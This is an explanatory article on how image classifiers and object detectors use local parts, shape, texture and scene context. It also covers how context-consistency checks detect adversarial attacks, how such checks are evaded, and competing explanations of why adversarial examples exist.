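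1. Take overlapping square patches from all over the picture. The patches are 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version.
2. Turn each patch into 2,048 numbers, and use them to compute a raw score for each of the 1,000 labels. No other patch affects this step.
3. Average each label's scores over all the patches.
4. Apply softmax to the averages.

With N patches, the calculation for label k is

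score of k = [sₖ(patch 1) + sₖ(patch 2) + … + sₖ(patch N)] / N

where sₖ is the score that a single patch gives to that label. An average does not depend on the order of its terms, so the positions of the patches play no part. If three patches give "flamingo" scores of 9, 0 and 3, the average is 4 wherever the patch with the beak happens to be.

Brendel and Bethge found that 17-pixel patches were enough for BagNets to match AlexNet's top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the five highest-ranked. Two other comparisons cover all three patch sizes. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports top-five accuracy, and *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) reports the accuracy of the first choice.

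| Classifier | Share of the picture in one patch | Right label in top five | Right first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 0.2% | 70.0% | 41.4% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 0.6% | 80.3% | 55.1% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 2.2% | 86.4% | 61.3% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | no limit | 92.9% | 76.1% |

A network can therefore do well on ImageNet without learning how parts fit together. There is still a 15-point gap in top-1 accuracy, which could come from how parts are arranged or from features too large to fit in a 33-pixel patch.

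The patches that contribute most to a label are sometimes odd. BagNets often identify a tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. A BagNet mistook a photograph labelled "miniskirt" for a "book jacket" because of prominent letters in the image.

To find out whether ordinary networks work the same way as BagNets, Brendel and Bethge compared the two directly. In one test, they scrambled photographs with an algorithm that preserves the statistics of local features. The accuracy of VGG-16, an ordinary convolutional network, fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, although people found many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognise. The algorithm does not work properly with ResNets, so this result does not extend to them.

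Another test blanked out patches covering about a quarter of a photograph, first one at a time and then all together. For a BagNet, the effect of blanking them all must equal the sum of the separate effects if the patches are far enough apart. By the same rule, a picture of five unconnected wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. VGG-16 nearly followed this rule for parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks followed it less closely, so they do combine information from distant parts to some extent.

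### Shape against texture

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether shape or texture determines how an image is classified when the two conflict. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make 1,280 *cue-conflict* images. In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a cat with an elephant's skin "Indian elephant" with 63.9 per cent confidence. Ten people also saw each picture for a fraction of a second and chose one of 16 categories.

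When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. The figure was 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16. Both people and networks also commonly gave answers that matched neither, which these figures exclude.

The preference for texture comes from training rather than the network's design. The researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose shape 81 per cent of the time. It put the right label in its top five for 79 per cent of repainted test pictures, while a BagNet with 9-pixel patches, trained the same way, did so for only 10 per cent. Convolutional networks can evidently learn to use larger structures when small patches are not enough.

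A network that chooses the cat over the elephant skin might be responding to an ear or a paw rather than the whole cat. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tried to separate these possibilities with pictures that had little or no texture. Neither AlexNet nor VGG-19 ranked the right label first for any of 40 outline drawings. VGG-19 did much better with 40 black silhouettes, placing the right label in its top five for 20 of them, so it used some information from their edges.

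The researchers then took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised, including a camel and a violin, and moved their parts around. The network still ranked the right label in its top five for five of the six. Ten students who saw each silhouette for one second identified 23 per cent of the scrambled objects and 97 per cent of the intact ones. When the researchers kept the overall shape but gave it jagged edges, the network failed to recognise the objects, while people had no difficulty. They concluded that such networks use local contours, such as the curve of a hammer's claw, but have no access to an object's global shape.

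The six pictures don't support a conclusion as strong as "no access". On average, VGG-19's confidence in the right label was 2.26 times as high before scrambling as after. Some of that loss may come from new edges where the parts were cut, but a network that used only local contours should not have lost so much. The experiment does show that VGG-19 could often recognise objects without the normal arrangement of their parts, which people mostly could not.

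### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the cue-conflict test pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the picture. It also contained contours. The "bottle texture", for example, was a picture of many bottles. People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects. Doshi and colleagues' results support the point about backgrounds, because shape scores rose substantially across 86 networks when they removed the texture around the object.

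Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. They used 800 photographs in 16 categories and measured how much accuracy remained. Cutting each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the tiles disrupted *global shape*, and a 6 × 6 grid disrupted *local shape* as well. A smoothing filter weakened texture while largely keeping edges, and converting to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people took the same test, seeing each picture for 200 milliseconds. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

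| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80 per cent of its accuracy on images without fine texture, but only 28 per cent after the 6 × 6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape.

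Texture is a fine, repeating surface pattern, such as fur. Local shape is the form of a single part, such as an ear or a wheel. Global shape is the object's outline and the layout of its parts. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the tiles of a 3 × 3 grid are about 75 pixels across, so many parts stay whole and only their layout changes. The tiles of a 6 × 6 grid are about 37 pixels across, so the cuts go through the parts. The basic ResNet-50 classified objects fairly well when their parts were whole but in the wrong places, and badly when the parts were cut up.

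This finding challenges the claim that networks use only texture, but it does little to weaken the claim that they neglect how parts are arranged, because an ear is still a local feature. The finding is also consistent with the success of BagNets, since a 33-pixel patch can hold a beak or a typewriter key. A BagNet would probably also do badly on a 6 × 6 shuffle, because nearly every such patch would straddle a cut.

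People kept 96.5 per cent of their accuracy after the 3 × 3 shuffle, so they did not need the normal layout for these photographs either. An elephant's trunk is enough to identify an elephant wherever it appears in the image. The test measures how well viewers manage without the normal arrangement of parts, but they may still use that arrangement when other cues are missing.

The comparison between texture and shape is also uneven. By the researchers' own measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter preserved about 52 per cent of the texture information, while the 6 × 6 shuffle preserved about 18 per cent of the shape information. The larger drop after shuffling is therefore partly due to the stronger treatment. Shuffling also adds artificial edges, and it resembles alterations used in some modern training methods, which could help networks trained that way.

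The cues a network relies on also depend on the kind of image. ResNet-50s that the team trained on satellite and aerial images relied much more on texture, and networks for medical images often relied on colour. A network seems to learn whichever cues predict the labels in its training data.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, raise a further problem with the usual shape score, which depends only on the ratio of correct shape answers to correct texture answers. A network that gets the shape right for 8 per cent of pictures and the texture for 2 per cent has the same score as one that gets 80 and 20 per cent, though it recognises far less. The score can also rise because a network gets worse at recognising texture. When convolutional networks could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, they named the shape in only 4 per cent of cue-conflict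 images and the texture in 21 per cent, so most of their answers matched neither.

Kim and colleagues made clearer pictures that each contain only shape or only texture, and the same kinds of network recognised 46 per cent of the shapes and 63 per cent of the textures. These figures may be higher than for typical objects, because the categories were chosen for their distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, or distinctive textures, such as strawberries. The results show that convolutional networks can recognise some objects without texture, but because the study counted local details as shape, they do not show whether the networks use whole objects or parts.

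### The same pieces in a different order

To test whether classifiers use the arrangement of parts, Doshi and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ only in the order of their pieces. Each pair uses the same 16 square pieces, which show one animal, such as a wolf, in one order and another, such as an elephant, in a different order. There are 72 pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal. A model gets credit for a pair only if it labels both pictures correctly, so random guessing would succeed 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2 per cent, of the time.

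| Model | Pairs with both animals correct |
|---|---|
| BagNets, three patch sizes | 1.4–5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labelled photographs | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 77.8% |

The best of the 86 models came close to people's scores. They included DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns from pictures without labels, and SigLIP, which learns to match pictures with text. The BagNets' low scores suggest that local features, including those where two pieces meet, are not enough to pass the test.

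The two ViT-B/16 models have similar designs and almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (76.4 per cent for the one trained on labels and 75.0 for SigLIP), but their scores on the rearranged animals differ by 54 points. A network that can relate distant patches therefore does not necessarily use the arrangement of parts, and its ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to whether it does. SigLIP's advantage must come largely from its training, but both the task and the data were different, so this comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

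Doshi and colleagues also restricted each patch in DINOv2, one layer at a time, to exchanging information only with its nearest neighbours. In the middle layers, this made the score drop steeply. When they instead blocked the neighbours and allowed only distant patches, the score hardly changed. DINOv2 apparently recognises these animals by combining information from across the picture.

BagNets thus ignore the arrangement of parts by design, and an ordinary ResNet-50 largely ignores it too, but the best models of 2025 do use it. However, the test pictures are simple computer-generated paintings of animals on grey backgrounds. A model that uses arrangement when it has to may still rely on an ear or some fur when these are visible in a photograph.

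### Familiar objects in unusual poses

Turning an object over changes where its parts appear in the picture but not how they are attached to each other, so someone who knows how a school bus is put together can recognise it upside down. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested the network Inception-v3 on detailed 3D models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles and street furniture. The network labelled 83 per cent of ordinary views correctly. When the objects were shown at random angles, positions and distances, the median accuracy across the 30 objects fell to 3.09 per cent.

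That figure exaggerates the effect of rotation, because some random placements put the object far from the camera, where it looks small, and the correct answers came mostly from closer views. But turning an object only 8 to 10 degrees from a correctly labelled pose could be enough to cause an error. Adding misclassified poses of the 30 objects to the training data did not help much with other objects of the same kinds. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) explains that more data is not an easy remedy because developers would need a very large number of photographs of objects in unusual poses, or a large collection of high-quality 3D models, and neither existed.

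*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) gave people and newer networks the same test. The test showed 51 objects upright and rotated, without backgrounds, and offered two labels for each picture, so guessing would score 50 per cent. On rotated objects, people with unlimited time scored 98.9 per cent and the best network trained only for vision scored 70.1 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that handles both pictures and text, scored 97.7 per cent, though other models of that kind did much worse.

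The researchers had chosen nearly half of the rotated pictures because a network called EfficientNet got them wrong, which made the test harder for networks. On the other rotated pictures, the best vision network scored 82 per cent and people were still almost perfect. EfficientNet failed on 14.5 per cent of random rotations. Inception-v3 had a far higher error rate in the earlier study by Alcorn and colleagues, but the two figures are not directly comparable because that study also varied the object's position and distance.

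When people saw a picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy on rotated objects fell towards that of the networks, while upright objects remained much easier. Ollikka and colleagues infer that recognising an unusual pose takes extra mental processing. The vision-only networks make a single pass through their layers, so they cannot spend longer on a difficult picture. But people who had only a glance still made different mistakes from the networks, so lack of time does not fully explain the difference.

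### Does relying on shape protect a network?

Geirhos and colleagues found that their shape-trained ResNet-50 coped better with most kinds of distortion, such as noise and changes in contrast. Training a network on both ordinary and repainted photographs also lowered its error score on a benchmark of 15 corruptions, from 76.7 to 69.3. These distortions were not designed to fool a network, so the results do not show that either network would resist an adversarial perturbation. The improvement on distortions may not come from shape either, since Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that repainted training pictures can make a network more robust whether or not it relies more on shape.

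The connection does appear in the other direction. Doshi and colleagues compared networks adversarially trained with different perturbation budgets and found that those trained with larger budgets chose shape over texture more often. Their scores on the rearranged animals hardly changed. Training on repainted pictures also led to many more shape choices, with little or no improvement on the animals. Adversarial training can thus make a network much harder to fool and more likely to choose shape without teaching it much about how parts fit together.

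Models that scored higher on the rearranged animals also tended to be more robust to noise. The correlation across the 86 models was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for the usual shape score. But random noise reduces accuracy far less than a calculated perturbation of the same size, so robustness to noise is poor evidence that a model can resist an attack.

There is also little reason to expect that relying on shape would by itself protect a network, because small changes to many pixels can add up in a score for "ears above eyes" just as they do in a score for fur.

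## Do classifiers use the surrounding scene, and does it protect them?

Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, studied how well people recognise an object that does not fit its scene. They described five relations that normally hold between an object and its setting, and made pictures that broke one or more of them. Their examples use a fire hydrant:

- Support: the hydrant floats in the air.
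- Interposition: the building behind the hydrant shows through it.
- Probability: the hydrant stands in a kitchen.
- Position: the hydrant is in a street, but on top of a mailbox.
- Size: the hydrant is bigger than a building.

Participants learned the name of a target object, saw a scene for 150 milliseconds, and decided whether the object at a marked position was the target. Breaking any relation except interposition made them slower and less accurate, and breaking several at once generally made them even worse. A hydrant on a mailbox caused as much difficulty as one in a kitchen. People could therefore tell at a glance where in a street a hydrant should be, as well as whether it belonged in the scene at all. In a second experiment, participants looked for the broken relations instead and could detect them from equally brief views.

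In *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019), Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman measured how much the surrounding scene helps people recognise an object. They ran ten experiments with 80 people each, using photographs of everyday scenes with objects from 55 categories. In most of the experiments, a box marked the position of the object, the picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant named the object by typing one word. When people saw only the object, they correctly named 14 per cent of the smallest objects and 67 per cent of the largest. Showing the whole photograph multiplied accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects but only by 1.1 for the largest.

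Even quite blurred surroundings helped people. The surroundings helped less when the researchers cut them into 16 or more pieces and shuffled the pieces, and a texture with the same local statistics as the scene did not help at all. People evidently use the layout of a scene as well as its colours and textures.

A misleading scene also makes people worse at recognizing objects. When Zhang and colleagues pasted objects into photographs where they did not belong, people recognized them less accurately than objects shown with almost no surroundings. So a classifier's lower accuracy on strange backgrounds does not by itself show that it sees differently from people, at least when people get only a glance.

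### How much classifiers rely on the background

A commercial labelling service labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 99 per cent confidence. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore" (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, 2018).

To study the problem systematically, they used photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. They trained an Inception-v3 network to recognise animals at ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on new photographs from those locations and nine others. The table gives the share of photographs the network mislabelled.

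| | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Photograph cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The error rate more than doubled at new locations, although the region and the overall mix of species were similar. Beery and colleagues suspected that such algorithms rely mostly on "rote pattern-matching". The error rate also more than doubled for cropped photographs, which show little background, so the background cannot be the only cause. New locations also differ in lighting, and a different camera position changes how the animal itself looks. Researchers still use these photographs to test recognition in unfamiliar places. *WildIng* (2026), for example, uses them alongside pictures from the African savanna.

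In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of the background by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They grouped the labels into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, so guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time. Networks they trained only on backgrounds, with the objects removed, reached about 40 to 50 per cent accuracy.

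Backgrounds also affected classification when the object was visible. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classified 82.3 per cent of objects on a background from another photograph of the same class, and 76.3 per cent on a background from a random class. Both sets of pictures were made by cutting and pasting, so the six-point difference comes from the background's content. The difference was about 8 to 14 points for the other ImageNet networks tested, and 13 to 22 points for networks trained on only the nine classes. The researchers could not explain why the nine-class networks relied more on backgrounds.

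A background chosen by an attacker can cause many more errors than a random one. For 87.5 per cent of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made the network give the background's class instead of the object's. A single insect background could make a network label up to 52 per cent of other objects as insects. The attack leaves the object's pixels unchanged and requires no gradients, only a collection of ordinary photographs to try as backgrounds.

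When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy on such pictures rose by 17.3 percentage points. But it did slightly worse on ordinary photographs, where the background is a useful clue. More accurate networks generally lost less accuracy when the background changed, even though they got more information from backgrounds alone.

Newer models have the same weakness. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the gaps, and inserted other objects that varied in how closely they were related to the originals. They tested 35 models, including vision transformers and CLIP, an image-and-language model. Every model's accuracy fell steadily as the inserted object became less related to the original, by about 9 to 19 percentage points in total.

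The researchers treated two labels as closely related when ten trained classifiers used similar weights for them. Measures based on a dictionary of word meanings or on CLIP's text gave different curves, so the steady decline in accuracy depends on what classifiers treat as similar. The decline came mostly from nature scenes. In some scenes with human surroundings, accuracy rose as the object became less related to the background.

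### An elephant in the living room

An object can also change how a detector labels the things around it. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at various places in a picture of a living room. A leading object detector missed the elephant in many of these places and labelled it a chair in one. In some versions, the detector no longer found a cup or a book that it had found without the elephant, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

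The researchers then moved pasted objects across 29 photographs in steps of five pixels and checked whether the detector still found the original objects. By a fairly loose standard, 20.6 per cent of positions disrupted the original detections. In many of these, the pasted object covered part of another one, which would make that object harder for anyone to recognise. When the researchers counted only positions where it covered no detected object, the figure was 4.5 per cent. Pasted objects therefore did affect detections at a distance, but much less often than the most striking pictures suggest.

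People in the experiments by Biederman and colleagues did not have this problem. A misplaced object was harder for them to recognise, but it did not affect how well they recognised other objects in the same scene.

An unlikely combination of objects is only one possible cause of these errors. Cutting and pasting leaves unnatural edges that were absent from the detector's training images. The detector also discards overlapping boxes, so when one box is lost, another that it had suppressed can reappear. Rosenfeld and colleagues found similar errors when they copied an object to another place in the same photograph, which introduces no unfamiliar combination.

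They also showed that irrelevant pixels can affect a classifier's decision. A detector labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the detector's box around the cat did not change the label, but blacking out everything except the cat corrected it. When the researchers then put random noise outside the box, the label became "dog". The noise did not depict a scene, so the detector's sensitivity to surroundings is partly sensitivity to any pixels near the object.

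### Using the scene without relating it to the object

A network can neglect how an object's parts fit together and still rely too much on the background, because grass and water are local features, just as fur is. A BagNet, which ignores how the parts of an image are arranged, can identify a fish partly by the greenish background around it. Training raises the weight of any feature that helps predict the label, whether the feature belongs to the object or to something next to it.

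Suppose a classifier has two labels, "cow" and "seashore". A cow adds 5 to the "cow" score, a pasture adds 3 more, and a beach adds 7 to the "seashore" score. A cow in a pasture then scores 8 for "cow" and 0 for "seashore", which softmax turns into 99.97 per cent for "cow". A cow on a beach scores 5 and 7, which gives 88 per cent for "seashore". The classifier uses the scene in both pictures, but only by adding up separate pieces of evidence. No step in the calculation represents a cow standing on a beach, which is unusual but possible.

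Real networks are more complicated, but some of their errors look like a competition of this kind. Bersch and colleagues examined how a vision transformer combines information from its patches into a final answer. In some errors, many patches still indicated the correct object, but the network lost that information when it combined them. Using the patches to reconsider the final answer raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures studied. But most of the extra errors on unrelated backgrounds occurred when few patches indicated the object at all.

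The people who detected a misplaced hydrant in a brief view instead used what they knew about streets and hydrants to judge whether the two fitted together. A program can make a similar judgement if developers add it as a separate step.

### Checking whether the labels fit together

The idea of using context to help computers recognise things dates to the 1970s and 1980s, according to Jamali and colleagues. A *context-consistency check* applies this idea to security. The program learns which objects usually occur together, and often where they appear, then raises an alarm if a label does not fit the rest of the picture.

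Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*, built such a check from a language model. It works only with the detector's output and never looks at the pixels:

1. Divide the picture into a grid of three by three cells, and write each detected object as a "word" made of its label and its cell. With 80 labels there are 80 × 9 = 720 possible words.
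2. Hide one word, and have the language model predict it from the others. The model has learned from the correct labels of many photographs.
3. Record the probability that the model gives to the hidden word.
4. Repeat this for every object. The lowest probability is the consistency score of the whole picture, and a score below a chosen threshold raises an alarm.

Suppose a detector finds a zebra crossing, a street name plate, a car and a stop sign. With the stop sign hidden, the model might assign a probability of 60 per cent to a stop sign, 25 per cent to a traffic light and 1 per cent to a speed limit sign. Suppose each of the other objects gets at least 30 per cent when it is hidden. The lowest value is then at least 30 per cent, which is above a threshold of 5 per cent, so the picture passes. If an attacker makes the detector label the stop sign a speed limit sign, the lowest value falls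 to 1 per cent or less and the check raises an alarm.

The same example shows two weaknesses in the check. If the attacker chooses "traffic light" instead, that label gets 25 per cent and may well pass. If a road crew has put up a real speed limit sign beside the crossing, the list of labels is identical to the one from the attack, so the check raises a false alarm. No threshold can separate the real sign from the attack, because the check receives the same information in both cases.

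Yin and colleagues tested the check on attacks that changed an object's label, created a false object or hid a real one. The table shows its results with the YOLO detector on two collections of photographs, COCO (7.7 objects per picture on average) and PASCAL VOC (2.3). A score of 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

| Attack | PASCAL VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Changed label | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| False object | 0.90 | 0.88 |
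| Hidden object | 0.74 | 0.55 |

The check was little better than guessing at detecting a hidden object in COCO pictures, because a crowded scene usually still makes sense with one object missing. This gap is serious because a car that misses a pedestrian may be more dangerous than one that detects a pedestrian who is not there. The researchers left out pictures with a single object, where the method has no context to use.

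### The cost in false alarms

An earlier check from the same group also uses what the detector has computed from the pixels. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) adds this check to Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes many regions that might contain objects and then labels each one. For every region, the program records the region's own features and how information from other regions and the whole scene alters them. Each label has an *auto-encoder*, a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The auto-encoder for "speed limit sign" has learned only from regions with that label, so it should do badly at rebuilding the input from a stop sign at a junction that the detector has mislabelled as a speed limit sign. The program raises an alarm when the rebuilding error is large.

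The researchers tested this on 1,000 altered stop signs that the detector had mislabelled. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms on unaltered regions. The table shows the share of altered signs caught at different false-alarm rates.

| | 0.1% false alarms | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full check | 54% | 74% | 89% | 93% |
| Region's own features only | 33% | 64% | 83% | 91% |
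| Feature squeezing, which uses no context | 0% | 0% | 3% | 8% |

A check on the region's own features, shown in the middle row, caught 64 per cent of the altered signs at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Adding information about how regions relate to each other raised this to 74 per cent. The region's features include some context, because the detector's later layers respond to large areas of the picture, but they also describe the sign itself, so the 74 per cent cannot all be credited to the scene.

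The false alarm rates apply to single regions, and a detector may propose hundreds of regions in one picture. If a picture had 100 unaltered regions and their errors were independent, a rate of 0.1 per cent per region would cause at least one false alarm in 9.5 per cent of pictures (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), and a rate of 1 per cent would do so in 63 per cent. The true figures are probably lower, because many regions overlap and tend to fail together. Even so, a car that processes many frames a second could not stop for every alarm.

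These rates come from ordinary COCO photographs and would probably be higher for real but unusual scenes, such as the cow on the beach, because the check treats a poor fit as a sign of an attack. People can notice that something is out of place and still know what it is, but the check's alarm doesn't indicate whether the detector's label should be kept. An attack on one object can also cause a false alarm about another that is correctly labelled. In one picture, an attack changed the label of a horse, and the check flagged the person beside it. Li and colleagues report that this rarely happened.

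The attackers in these tests had full knowledge of the detector but did not try to evade the check. *ADC* (2021) presents attacks on object detectors meant to also evade context-consistency checks.

### Hiding an object from the corner of the picture

A detector's use of context can help an attacker. Fast detectors such as YOLO process the whole picture at once, so pixels far from an object can influence whether the detector finds it. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, used this to hide objects from the detector. They placed a patch in the top left corner of the picture, where it covered less than 6 per cent of the area and none of the target objects. For each category, such as trains, they adjusted the patch on one set of photographs to lower the detector's confidence in that category, then tested it on other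 photographs.

Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. The attack lowered the average score over 20 categories from 76.9 to 56.2. The score for aeroplanes fell from 79.3 to 29.7, while the score for dining tables hardly changed. In a similar test with patches made for individual pictures, putting a plain white patch, a patch of random noise or a picture of an unrelated object in the corner had almost no effect.

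The researchers attribute the attack's success to the detector's use of context. The patch exploits the connections through which a detector normally receives information about an object's surroundings. Those connections transmit a calculated pattern as easily as a view of railway tracks, so the patch can fool the detector without showing a place where trains would be unlikely.

If this explanation is right, weakening the connections should protect the detector. Saha and colleagues tried several ways to weaken them and attacked each resulting detector separately.

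| Detector | Average precision without patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YOLOv2 | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| Trained with a penalty for using pixels outside the object's box | 76.1 | 64.8 |
| Trained with objects pasted into unrelated pictures | 65.7 | 60.4 |
| Late filters reduced to a single position | 59.6 | 59.6 |

The last detector cannot combine information over such large areas, and the patch had no effect on it. This is good evidence that the attack depends on distant pixels. But the restriction also removed much of what the detector needed, including its ability to detect large objects. The penalty was a better compromise. The detector with the penalty was almost as accurate as the ordinary one on unaltered pictures and scored higher under attack than any of the others, although the patch still lowered its score by more than 11 points.

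The attackers had full access to each detector and added the patches digitally, so the results do not show how well a poster beside a road would work.

### Changing several labels at once

Yin and colleagues acknowledged that their check cannot detect a change that suits the scene, such as a bus relabelled as a car. They argued that these attacks matter less, because a self-driving car would still avoid hitting a bus it mistook for a car. That is reasonable if the attacker can change only one label, since the rest of the scene then limits which false labels would fit.

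An attacker who can alter the whole picture can also change what the detector finds around the target object. In the earlier street scene, "speed limit sign" did not fit beside a zebra crossing and a street name plate. If the attacker also makes the detector miss those two, its output contains only a car and a speed limit sign, which often appear together.

*Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022) describes this kind of attack against systems with an explicit context check. The attacker counts how often each pair of labels occurs together in the training photographs. In the simplest version, a list of labels is consistent if every pair in it has occurred together. The attacker chooses a list of false labels that passes this test and calculates one perturbation to produce them all. The system under attack checks for consistency using the same kind of counts, so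 anyone with similar photographs can work out in advance which lists will probably pass.

Choosing false labels that fit the scene also helps attackers when there is no separate check. Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, note that a detector's decision about one object often depends on the others, which makes it harder to attack than an ordinary classifier. They chose false labels based on which objects occur together and their usual relative positions and sizes. Against detectors whose details they did not know, their attacks had success rates up to 20 percentage points higher than those of earlier methods.

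## Why do such images exist at all?

A context check flags an attack only after it has changed a detector's output. Whether better use of context could prevent the fooling itself depends on why adversarial examples exist, and researchers have not agreed on an answer. An early proposal, the linear account, was that many tiny changes add up in one score. In later proposals, the cause is the training photographs, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, or the way networks store information. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but each implies a prediction that the others do not.

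| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Fragile features | A network can learn to label ordinary photographs from perturbations alone |
| High-dimensional geometry | Every possible classifier is vulnerable, however well trained |
| Errors under noise | The error rate under random noise indicates how close the nearest adversarial example is |
| Oversized label regions | Networks whose label regions have fewer dimensions are harder to fool |
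| Superposition | Networks that pack fewer features into each layer are harder to fool |

### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that networks are vulnerable because they learn patterns that really do predict the correct label, even ones too faint for a person to notice. Some of these patterns do not survive small changes to a picture.

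Suppose a classifier separates cats (y = 1) from dogs (y = −1). A feature f is a number computed from a picture x, scaled so that its average over all pictures is zero. It is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0

which means that it tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs. It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

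A *fragile feature* is useful but not robust. For example, suppose one feature responds to ears and another to a very fine pattern, and y · f(x) averages 1 for each. If an attacker can lower the first average by 0.2 and the second by 3, they become 0.8 and −2. In ordinary photographs, the fine pattern predicts the animal as well as the ears do, but under attack it predicts the wrong one.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist by training a network on pictures that look mislabelled:

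1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose another label, such as "cat".
2. Calculate a small perturbation that makes an ordinarily trained network label the dog "cat".
3. Store the altered picture with the label "cat". A person still sees a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the results, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

If perturbations only exploited quirks of the first network, the new network would learn nothing that helped it recognise real cats. The researchers chose the new labels at random in one version of the experiment. In the other, they used a fixed rule that gave all the pictures of one class the same wrong label. The fixed rule is the harder test because a network that learned from what people can see would apply the rule to new photographs and get nearly all of them wrong.

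| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

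This would explain transfer, because networks trained on similar photographs would learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from these pictures were also easier to fool with alterations made for the ResNet-50.

They also tried the reverse, building a training set that contained mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with some resistance to attack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. With an attack budget of 3/255, the resulting network labelled 42.2 per cent of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 3.7 per cent after training on the original pictures. At 8/255 it labelled only 2 per cent correctly, compared with 61.6 per cent for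 an adversarially trained network. Crawford and colleagues found that fragile features had returned, so filtering the training pictures is a poor substitute for adversarial training.

### Replies to the experiment

The online journal Distill published six replies, which Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) summarise in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Two initially sceptical researchers reproduced the experiment with mislabelled pictures. Nobody reported a failed replication, but the respondents disagreed about what the results mean.

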